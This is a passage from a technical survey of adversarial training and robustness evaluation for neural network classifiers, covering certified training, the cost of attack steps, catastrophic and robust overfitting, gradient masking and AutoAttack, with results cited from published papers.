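If a share $p$ of starting points led to a higher maximum, all 100,000 restarts would miss it with probability $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.00003. For the images tested, higher maxima that attract more than about three in 100,000 starting points are therefore unlikely. This is strong evidence about what other attacks from random starts would find, but higher maxima that attract fewer starting points could still exist. In the 784-pixel toy example, only a share of about $10^{-708}$ of starting points leads to the maximum.

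If all ten restarts of an ordinary evaluation fail, the same calculation rules out only regions that cover more than 26% of the ball. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no perturbation of size 0.1 that made a small convolutional network misclassify an image of an eight. An exhaustive search found one of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

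### Certified training

If solvers are too slow and attacks can miss the maximum, a trainer can instead minimize an upper bound on the robust loss. This is certified training. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, let $\mu$ be the vector of midpoints of the incoming intervals and $r$ the vector of their half-widths. The outgoing ones are

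$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to both ends of the interval. For a single linear unit, the half-width is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the exact worst case from the linear classifier. The error enters in later layers, because the intervals ignore that all units in a layer respond to the same perturbation.

At the output, the method gives the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest, then computes the cross-entropy of these scores. Cross-entropy increases when the correct class's score falls or another class's score rises, so the result is at least the robust loss. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter result by bounding the differences between scores directly. Suppose the correct class scores $t+1$ and the other scores $t$, where $t$ lies between 0 and 2, so the correct class always wins by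 1. Bounding each score separately pairs the correct class's lowest score, 1, with the other's highest, 2, and the correct class appears to lose by 1. Subtracting the scores before bounding them gives the true margin of 1.

Upper and lower bounds go wrong at different models. Let $\phi$ be the average robust loss and $\phi_V$ the average upper bound, with global minimizers $\theta^*$ and $\theta_V$. Then

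$$\phi(\theta_V)\;\le\;\phi_V(\theta_V)\;\le\;\phi_V(\theta^*)\;=\;\phi(\theta^*)+\big[\phi_V(\theta^*)-\phi(\theta^*)\big].$$

When training minimizes an upper bound on the robust loss, the chosen model's robust loss exceeds the best achievable by at most the looseness of the bound at the *best* model. When training minimizes the loss under an attack, the excess is at most the attack's shortfall at the *chosen* model, and this training favours models at which the shortfall is large. Certified training can reject good models because it cannot certify them. Suppose one model has a robust loss of 0.3 and an upper bound of 2, and another has a robust loss of 0.5 and an upper bound of 0.6. Certified training selects the second because its bound is lower. The second model's robust loss is 0.2 higher, but it is guaranteed to be at most 0.6.

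Interval training is fast but sensitive to the training schedule. Gowal and colleagues report 3.5 seconds per pass over MNIST for a small network, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for training with seven PGD steps. They start at $\epsilon=0$ and slowly raise the radius while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. Without the gradual increase in radius, none of their MNIST networks at $\epsilon=0.4$ exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is about chance.

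### The cost in accuracy

Making a network certifiable lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. The table gives Gowal and colleagues' 2018 error rates. The PGD column uses 200 steps and ten restarts, and the last column is the solver's upper bound on the robust error.

| Data and radius | Training | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 0.7% | 3.7% | none |
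| MNIST, 0.3 | Intervals | 1.7% | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 15.5% | 42.0% | none |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 29.8% | 45.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 20.3% | 76.0% | none |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

For the PGD-trained networks, the solver proved nothing useful within its time limit. These networks may well be more robust than the interval-trained ones on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but this comparison cannot show whether they are. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the interval-trained networks appear more robust even under PGD attack. Gowal and colleagues caution that this holds only for the network sizes they tried. Under a shorter attack, a published PGD-trained network had an error of 53%, while their own large interval-trained network had 60%.

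On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with $\epsilon=1/255$, they certified 6.1% of the validation images. This is better than the 0.1% that a constant answer would achieve, but the network classified only 16% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 51% after ordinary training.

Training with crude interval bounds has often given better results than training with tighter relaxations, even though the looseness of the bound at the best model limits certified training. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$, Gowal and colleagues also trained networks with the dual of the linear relaxation. This gave a proven error of 26.9%, compared with 8.1% for intervals, and each pass over the data took two minutes for the small network. The dual method was competitive at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it matched intervals in Gowal and colleagues' runs, and its best published result was about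 four points better.

This is partly because training changes the network until the bound fits it. For an interval-trained MNIST network at $\epsilon=0.3$, interval bounds alone certified an error of at most 8.2%, almost the same as the solver's 8.1%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two figures were 55.9% and 50.0%, so the interval bound was still somewhat loose. Bounds fit poorly on networks trained without regard to them. On the small ordinary networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best certified distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm was less than half the true distance.

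### Mixing the two bounds

The leading methods are still based on intervals. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes three that improve on plain interval bound propagation (IBP).

- CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the inner layers and uses a tighter linear relaxation to bound the output. During training it gradually switches to intervals alone.
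- SABR runs PGD first and then propagates a smaller box, with half-width $\tau\epsilon$, around the point that the attack found.
- MTL-IBP minimizes $\alpha$ times the interval loss plus $1-\alpha$ times the loss under PGD.

The last two combine the upper bound with the lower one, and suitable settings turn either into ordinary adversarial training. MTL-IBP's loss lies between the two bounds, so for each input some $\alpha$ would make it equal to the robust loss. For example, if the attack reaches a loss of 0.4, the interval bound is 1.4 and the robust loss is 0.5, the right value is $\alpha=0.1$. This value is unknown during training and varies with the input and the parameters. The combined loss is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound, and the certificates have to come from a complete verifier after training.

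According to Kaulen and colleagues, certified networks still do far worse on unperturbed images than ordinarily trained ones. They also question how much the field has progressed. Earlier papers usually compared methods at one setting each, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned all the methods automatically with the same budget and compared the whole range of trade-offs. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published ones on both ordinary and certified accuracy.

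With this tuning, recent methods improved on older ones by less than originally reported, especially at larger radii. No method was best in every setting. SABR generally did best in settings with high standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP did best in those with high certified accuracy. Some of the earlier gains must therefore have come from tuning the newer method better, which is also a reason to distrust comparisons between certified and adversarial training that use only one setting.

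### Solving the inner problem exactly during training

Training with an exact solver in place of PGD would be slow, judging by Tjeng and colleagues' timings. Their verifier averaged 3.7 seconds per test image on eight processors for the small fully connected PGD-trained network. One pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would therefore take over 61 hours, and 100 passes would take over eight months. More machines would shorten this, since each image is a separate problem, and solvers have improved since 2017. But Kaulen and colleagues say that hard verification problems often still can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. The solver would also maximize a margin, whereas the pointwise robust counterpart usually uses the cross-entropy.

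For a network with one hidden layer, a restriction on the weights makes the inner problem easy and the outer problem convex. Let the score be $\sum_j s_j\max(0,w_j^\top x)$ with fixed signs $s_j=\pm1$. Suppose we decide in advance, for every training input $i$ and unit $j$, whether the unit is on ($a_{ij}=1$) or off ($a_{ij}=0$) throughout the ball around $x_i$. This requires

$$w_j^\top x_i\ge\epsilon\|w_j\|_*\ \text{ if } a_{ij}=1,\qquad w_j^\top x_i\le-\epsilon\|w_j\|_*\ \text{ if } a_{ij}=0 .$$

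Every unit is then stable, so the score is linear in the perturbation, and the worst margin has the same kind of formula as for a linear classifier:

$$m_i=y_i\,v_i^\top x_i-\epsilon\|v_i\|_*,\qquad v_i=\sum_j a_{ij}s_jw_j .$$

This margin is concave in the weights, and the constraints are convex. Minimizing the average hinge or logistic loss of the worst margins is therefore a convex problem, and a standard solver can find its global minimum. That would meet the earlier proof's two conditions, that the attack is exact and the objective is fully minimized. Adversarial training of neural networks normally cannot guarantee these conditions.

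The guarantee covers only networks that follow the chosen pattern. The restriction excludes networks with units that switch on or off inside some ball, and one of those may be better. To find the best pattern, the trainer would have to solve one convex problem for each combination of patterns across the units. With $n$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions, a single unit can have on the order of $n^{d-1}$ patterns. Trying them all is possible for a few points in the plane, but not for images with 784 pixels.

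## Training experiments: what a stronger attack costs and gains

Exact solvers are too slow to use at every training step, so a trainer has to decide how much computation to spend on a gradient attack. Counting one forward-backward pass per attack step and one for the parameter update, training on $n$ images with a $K$-step attack takes about

$$(K+1)\times n\times\text{epochs}$$

passes, where an epoch is one run through the training set. With 50,000 images, 100 epochs and $K=10$, this comes to 55 million passes, compared with 5 million for ordinary training. Restarts multiply the number of attack steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, test their networks with 50 steps and ten restarts, and training with that attack would take 501 passes per image in every epoch.

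Their timings fit the formula closely. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 13.1 seconds for a method that needs one pass per image, 25.4 seconds with a one-step attack and 104.9 seconds with a seven-step attack. The formula predicts about 26 and 105 seconds for the two attacks. An implementation can be somewhat faster if it skips the parameter gradients during attack steps, which need only the gradient with respect to the input. Computing the parameter gradients takes roughly a third of a full pass.

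### Where extra steps stop paying

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, varied the number of attack steps $K$ and tested every network with AutoAttack. They started from a normally trained network and ran 30 epochs of adversarial training. The step size was $2.5\epsilon/K$, so the total distance an attack could travel was the same for every $K$. Each cell of the table gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

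| Data and radius | 1 step, random start | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.4%, 36.0% | 83.4%, 44.1% | 82.5%, 45.5% | 82.3%, 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | – | 63.2%, 16.5% | 61.7%, 22.3% | 63.2%, 22.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 50.2%, 16.5% | 60.7%, 22.0% | – | 59.1%, 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 24.8%, 3.9% | 33.2%, 7.1% | 42.0%, 10.9% | 40.5%, 11.3% |
| Training time | 11 min | 15 min | 28 min | 50 min |

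On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the second attack step adds only four minutes of training and raises robust accuracy by eight points. Going from two steps to five adds another 13 minutes and raises robust accuracy by 1.3 points at 8/255 but 5.8 points at 16/255, where the loss has more room to curve inside the ball. Going from five to ten adds over 21 minutes and changes robust accuracy by less than half a point in every setting with results for both.

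*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found a similar plateau. With a fixed step size of $\epsilon/6$, raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 hardly changed the final robustness. Twelve such steps are enough to cross the ball. With 20 steps, the best step sizes were $\epsilon/2$ and $\epsilon/4$, in a range from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/8$.

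A plateau in $K$ does not prove that the attack finds the worst perturbations. In the 784-pixel toy example, a run that reaches the wrong corner stays there no matter how many more steps it takes. The plateau may also depend on the attack's objective, since the networks trained with BETA in an earlier table kept improving up to 20 steps, which took 181 passes per image for each update.

These comparisons fix the number of epochs, but a weaker attack allows more epochs for the same amount of compute. Wong and colleagues measured the shortest training time that reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with each attack. Seven-step PGD needed fewer epochs than one-step training (10 against 15), but more passes per image in total (80 against 30) and more time (17.5 minutes against 6.3).

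Changes outside the inner problem saved far more time. Mądry and colleagues' public code for seven-step PGD took 205 epochs and about 83 hours on the same graphics card. The 17.5-minute version used a different network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over the run.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly, a problem Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Over an epoch or two, accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rises.

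Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM was the training attack, so monitoring accuracy under it alone would have hidden the collapse. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

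This is the clearest real case of the earlier worry that training favours parameters at which the attack does badly. The training loss falls because the suboptimality gap widens, and the network ends up with almost no robustness. This is also gradient masking, where a network defeats an attack by giving it misleading gradients.

A loss with one perturbation variable shows how the gap can arise. Let $\delta$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the loss be $1+\sin(\pi\delta)$. At the original input, the loss is 1 and slopes upwards, so FGSM moves to $\delta=1$, where the loss is 1 again. The maximum is 2, at $\delta=0.5$. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches this maximum in two steps, but in one-step training the input appears to be one that the adversary cannot harm.

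FGSM is exact if the gradient keeps the same sign in every coordinate throughout the ball. To measure how far a network is from this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y),\,\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is uniformly random in the ball. It equals 1 for a loss that is linear there, and it is 0 for the sine example, because the gradient agrees with the one at the origin on half of the interval and opposes it on the other half. In their CIFAR-10 run, alignment fell sharply at the moment of collapse. Depth is not necessary for the effect. They also produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer, where even one filter can make the loss strongly nonlinear within the ball.

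Tsiligkaridis and Roberts detect the same change from the attack's path, using the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step, this method finds the corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball that the gradient's signs point to, then moves part of the way towards it:

$$\delta_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k+\gamma_k\,\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x+\delta_k,y)\big),\qquad \gamma_0=1 .$$

The result is a weighted average of corners. If the signs never change, all the corners are the same, and the perturbation has the greatest possible Euclidean length, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ for $d$ pixel values. Every change of sign pulls the average inwards. The distortion is the perturbation's Euclidean length divided by $\epsilon\sqrt d$. In the sine example, the first step goes to $1$ and the second, with $\gamma_1=2/3$, goes back to $-1/3$, so the distortion is one third.

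During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, distortion was high at epoch 15, when the network was most robust, and began to fall around epoch 23, as the collapse began. A two-step Frank-Wolfe attack was enough to show the drop, even though it fooled the network on only 16% of images. In collapsed networks, more than 30% of the gradient's signs changed between the two steps, compared with as few as 10% in robust networks.

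High distortion also explains the plateau in the first table. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove that if a $K$-step Frank-Wolfe attack ends with distortion close to 1, its end point must be close to the points it reached after fewer steps. If the parameter gradient changes smoothly with the perturbation, the resulting parameter updates are also close, so the extra steps add little to training. The theorem compares Frank-Wolfe attacks only with each other, not with the true maximum.

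### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to start FGSM from a random point in the ball, which Wong and colleagues popularized. With a step size of 10/255, their one-step training on CIFAR-10 reached 46.1% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Accuracy was 0.0% when FGSM started from the original image, and also when it started from a random point with a step size of 16/255, which always takes it to the boundary of the ball.

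With the random start, training still collapses, but at a larger radius or after more epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest usable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Researchers disagreed about why random starts help. Wong and colleagues suggested that because FGSM perturbs every pixel by exactly $\pm\epsilon$, the network learns to resist only those values, and that random starts add variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations pushed to the corners of the ball, where every pixel changes by exactly $\pm\epsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD. The difference is smaller than the spread of about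 0.2 points between runs, so this variety cannot be essential.

Their own explanation is that random starts shorten the perturbation. If the start is uniform and the step size is $\alpha\le2\epsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}} .$$

For $\alpha=1.25\epsilon$ this is $0.89\epsilon$, or about 7/255 when $\epsilon=8/255$. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. They therefore tried FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start. Robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start. FGSM with the full step of 8/255 and early stopping reached 36.4%.

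*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also concludes that randomness is unnecessary, but for a different reason. It argues that successful one-step training depends on being able to recover from collapses. In its experiments, random-start training collapsed after about 15,000 batches. FGSM without a random start went through several collapses and recoveries, but stayed robust if the trainer switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The two explanations are compatible, since a shorter step can make a collapse less likely and a random start can help training recover from one.

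A collapse is easy to detect with a short PGD attack. Wong and colleagues run five steps of PGD on a single training batch at the end of each epoch and stop training if accuracy has plunged. Early stopping preserves some robustness, but at large radii the model is still much less robust than one trained with PGD. At a radius of 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.2% robust accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD.

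They propose GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. This prevented the collapse even at large radii and brought robust accuracy close to that of ten-step PGD. The penalty contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate through a gradient computation, which is slow. When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training took 31.8 minutes and reached 36.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, while five-step PGD took 28.3 minutes and reached 45.5%. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts had to lower GradAlign's learning rate to make it train well, so the result may understate what the method can do, but it was also slower than five-step PGD, and speed is supposed to be one of its main attractions.

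Frank-Wolfe adversarial training can use distortion to adjust the number of attack steps. Each epoch starts with a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack on a few batches. If the average distortion is above a threshold, the method halves the number of steps for the rest of the epoch, and otherwise it adds two. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this reached 45.1% accuracy under AutoAttack in 16.9 minutes, almost matching five-step PGD in 60% of the time. Two-step PGD was only slightly less accurate, at 44.1%, and took 15.3 minutes.

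Later remedies change where the single step starts or ends. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several, including N-FGSM, FGSM-SDI and FGSM-MEP. N-FGSM uses stronger perturbations and doesn't project them back into the ball. FGSM-SDI learns a starting point for each image, and FGSM-MEP bases the starting point on perturbations from earlier epochs. The paper adds that none of the remedies it lists adequately explains the collapse. A good starting point is in effect an extra attack step. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* describes two-step PGD as FGSM started from a perturbation that FGSM itself produced.

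### What the cheaper procedures give up

Each of the procedures below drops some part of what an exact attack does.

| Procedure | Passes per image and update | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, $K$ steps | $K+1$ | maxima that its starting points do not lead to |
| FGSM | 2 | any response to a change in the gradient inside the ball |
| Random-start FGSM | 2 | the same, and often part of the radius |
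| "Free" training | 1 | an attack on the current parameters, and at first on the right images |
| Saddle-point dynamics | varies | the maximum at each update, and a strict limit on the perturbation |

"Free" adversarial training, from Shafahi and colleagues, computes the loss at the current parameters and perturbation, then gets the gradients for both from one backward pass. It uses them to update the parameters and move the perturbation by a full FGSM step at the same time. It repeats this $m$ times on each batch and divides the number of epochs by $m$, so it takes the same total computation as ordinary training.

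The parameter update therefore uses the perturbation from before the latest attack step. The method also carries the perturbation from one batch to the next, so the first update on a new batch trains on perturbations made for other images. With $m=8$ and the faster training schedule, Wong and colleagues measured 46.2% robust accuracy after 21 minutes of training. Random-start FGSM reached about the same accuracy in 12 minutes.

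When Wong and colleagues trained their own network with seven-step PGD, it reached 50.7% accuracy under attack, 4.6 points above their best one-step network. The PGD training took 69 minutes instead of 12, partly because it ran for 40 epochs instead of 30. Wong and colleagues say in their abstract that random-start FGSM is as effective as PGD training, but the PGD result it matches is the 45.8% published for Mądry and colleagues' network, which had a different architecture and was tested with a weaker attack of 20 steps and no restarts.

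On MNIST, PGD training and one-step training gave nearly equal robustness. At $\epsilon=0.3$, accuracy under PGD was 89.9% and 88.8%, respectively. Tjeng and colleagues' solver confirmed accuracies of 96.7% and 96.8% at $\epsilon=0.1$, so a weak attack cannot explain the robustness at that radius. The solver could not finish at the training radius of 0.3.

Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, update the perturbations alongside the parameters, much like gradient descent ascent. They replace the projection with a multiplier that grows when a perturbation is too large and pulls it back, so the size limit holds only asymptotically. Their convergence proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and strictly concave in the perturbation, which they acknowledge is not true of neural networks.

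Storing a perturbation for every training image, at four bytes per number, takes about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 224 by 224 pixels, it would take about 770 gigabytes.

Bilevel methods such as BETA keep the full search but lose the support of Danskin's theorem.

### Measuring the inner solution during training

The number of steps is a poor measure of how well an attack has converged on a particular image. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* ran APGD for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The iteration with the highest loss varied from image to image. AutoAttack's default limit often stopped the search too early, and even 500 iterations were not always enough.

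Wang and colleagues propose a measure for each image, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attack that has reached $\hat\delta$,

$$c(\hat\delta)=\max_{\delta\in S}\,\langle\nabla_\delta\ell,\,\delta-\hat\delta\rangle=\epsilon\|\nabla_\delta\ell\|_1-\langle\hat\delta,\nabla_\delta\ell\rangle ,$$

with the gradient taken at $\hat\delta$ and the second form valid for the $\ell_\infty$ ball. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a stationary point. For a concave loss, it is also the upper bound on the suboptimality gap given earlier.

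For a nonconcave loss, FOSC can show that an attack stopped too early, but not that it found the global maximum. In the sine example, FGSM's answer $\delta=1$ has a FOSC of $2\pi\approx6.3$, which correctly indicates that the attack could continue. But FOSC is zero both at the global maximum, $\delta=0.5$, and at $\delta=-1$, a local maximum where the loss is only 1.

FOSC also depends on the size of the gradient. Dividing the loss by ten divides every FOSC value by ten, although the attack is no closer to a maximum. This makes FOSC values hard to compare between networks or between stages of training.

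FOSC partly measures the same thing as gradient alignment and distortion. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) argues that, for a one-dimensional input and enough attack steps, a positive FOSC implies that not all of the attack's steps went in the same direction.

On an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues sorted attacked test images by FOSC and found that accuracy fell steadily as FOSC approached zero. Training set-ups with lower FOSC in the last epoch produced more robust networks, even though their training loss distributions were almost identical.

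They then asked at what stage of training it matters to solve the inner problem well. FOSC was lowest early in training, even with ten-step PGD, and they took this as a sign that the network might be overfitting to strong attacks. To test this, they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust, and the share of training images with a FOSC below 0.1 late in training rose from under 30% to over 35%. Low FOSC early on could also simply mean that the gradients are still small, but the experiment's result doesn't depend on why FOSC was low.

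Their full method sets a FOSC target that falls linearly from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. PGD stops perturbing an image as soon as its FOSC is below the target, so the network trains on weak attacks first and strong ones later. The table compares this "dynamic" training with ordinary PGD training and with an older curriculum that gradually increases the number of attack steps. The last column is for an attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss.

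| Network | Training | Without attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | PGD | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Eight layers | Curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide ResNet | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Wide ResNet | Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

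Dynamic training gains 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on the small network and 1.5 on the large one under the more damaging of the two attacks. Its main benefit on the small network is a six-point gain in ordinary accuracy. The results are stronger evidence for saving computation early in training than for a large gain in robustness.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In their runs, distortion declined gradually during training, which means that the loss became less linear and extra steps became more useful. Their adaptive method worked best with few steps at first and modestly more later. A schedule that starts with a weak attack must still avoid a collapse, which came after epoch 20 in the FGSM runs described above.

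Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem like Sinha and colleagues', except that the largest allowed FOSC replaces the attack's suboptimality gap. The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly concave throughout the ball. Sinha and colleagues justified this assumption with a penalty on distance, which Wang and colleagues do not use.

### Robust overfitting

Better inner solutions lower only one part of the error on new data. Let $\phi_A$ be the average training loss under the attack, $\phi$ the average robust loss on the same training images, and $\phi_{\text{test}}$ the average robust loss on new ones. Then

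$$\phi_{\text{test}}=\phi_A+\big[\phi-\phi_A\big]+\big[\phi_{\text{test}}-\phi\big].$$

The first bracket is the suboptimality gap, which grows suddenly during catastrophic overfitting. The second bracket is the difference between training and test images, and it would remain even if every attack were exact.

In PGD training this second difference becomes very large, which is called robust overfitting. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, report that PGD-trained networks can reach nearly zero robust error on the CIFAR-10 training images while the robust error on test images is as high as 44.19%. With ordinary training, a network with almost no training error has a test error of about 4%. Both robust error rates come from the same kind of attack, so a weak attack probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. It could still explain part of it, because training pushes the network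 to defeat the attack on the training images in particular.

After a certain point in training, test robustness gets worse while the training objective keeps improving. In the earlier table from Robey and colleagues, ten-step PGD training lost 4.1 points of robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints. In Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's experiments at the same radius, going from two attack steps to ten gained 1.3 points. The set-ups differ, but stopping at the right time can evidently matter more than using a much stronger attack.

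To look for the cause of robust overfitting, Tian and Mao saved the network at many points in a PGD training run. They used each saved network to perturb the training and test images, then trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images, without any further attack. On CIFAR-10, the new network's error on the perturbed test images rose from 3.6% to 23.9% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, just as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, it stayed low.

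The perturbed data therefore become harder to generalize from as training goes on, even for a network that wasn't used to create them. Tian and Mao attribute this to the perturbations, which become smaller but point in more varied directions for nearby inputs. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed both quantities together, and more decay reduced robust overfitting. This is a correlation, and they do not claim to have found the only cause. They note a contradiction between two earlier explanations, that robust overfitting comes from training images with high adversarial loss and that it comes from those with low loss. The remedies proposed by 2023 had reduced the robust test error by only a few points.

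### Larger networks, more data and language models

A trainer can also use the compute for extra attack steps to train a larger network or use more images instead. If the compute per pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters, ten-step training takes as much compute as one-step training of a network 5.5 times as large, or one-step training on 5.5 times as many images. More data addresses the difference between training and test images, which a stronger attack does not change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in 2020 that, in a re-evaluation of published defences, only methods using additional unlabelled data had improved on standard PGD training.

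The formula for training compute also applies to language models, but with a different perturbation set. An attack can perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, rather than the tokens themselves, which are discrete and cannot be moved slightly in the direction of a gradient. With ten attack steps, fine-tuning takes up to eleven times as much compute, while the one-step attack in *Small Data, Big Noise* only about doubles it.

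Perturbing embeddings within a ball also differs from rewriting a prompt. Most points in the ball correspond to no text, so the worst loss there can be higher than any rewording of similar size would cause. A paraphrase can also lie far outside the ball, so even an attack that solved the worst-case problem exactly within the ball would give no guarantee about that paraphrase.

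## Re-testing trained models with stronger attacks

Measuring a trained model's robustness raises the inner problem again, now on test images. The search is a little easier than in training, because any allowed perturbation that causes an error is enough, even if another has a higher loss. Running the network on the perturbed image confirms that an attack succeeded, but if an attack fails, another might still succeed. A network's accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and trying more attacks can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

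Different attacks often break different images, so testers combine them. Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly. Attack A breaks images 1 to 4, leaving 60% accuracy, and attack B breaks images 3 to 7, leaving 50%. An image counts as robust only if both attacks fail on it, so only images 8, 9 and 10 pass, and the combined accuracy is 30%. If image 8 has an adversarial example that neither attack finds, the true robust accuracy is at most 20%, but the measured figure is still 30%.

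### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is one example of gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. The gradients may be zero, noisy, or too changeable for an attack to follow.

Masking can be as simple as a change of scale. Let $z_j$ be the network's score for class $j$ and $p_j$ the resulting probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

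$$\nabla_x \ell=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla_x z_j .$$

If there are two classes and the correct one's score is 5 higher, the wrong one has a probability of 0.7%, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no predictions, but it raises the lead to 500 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about $10^{-217}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

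*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of the network's gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack much more successful. The overconfident text classifier trained with Danskin's Descent Direction had a similar fault.

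Attacking the margin instead of the cross-entropy avoids the vanishing probabilities, but the margin still grows and shrinks with the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference of scores. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is $-0.5$, and it is still $-0.5$ after multiplying all the scores by 100. It is positive only if the network makes an error.

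### AutoAttack

A tester who runs PGD has to choose the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is. Testers who proposed the defence themselves have little reason to keep looking for better settings. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

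- APGD on the cross-entropy runs once, for 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss runs 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, also run towards nine classes, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and observes the network's output, for up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack mainly because masked gradients do not affect that attack. The two APGD attacks alone take up to 1,000 gradient computations per image, a hundred times as many as a ten-step training attack.

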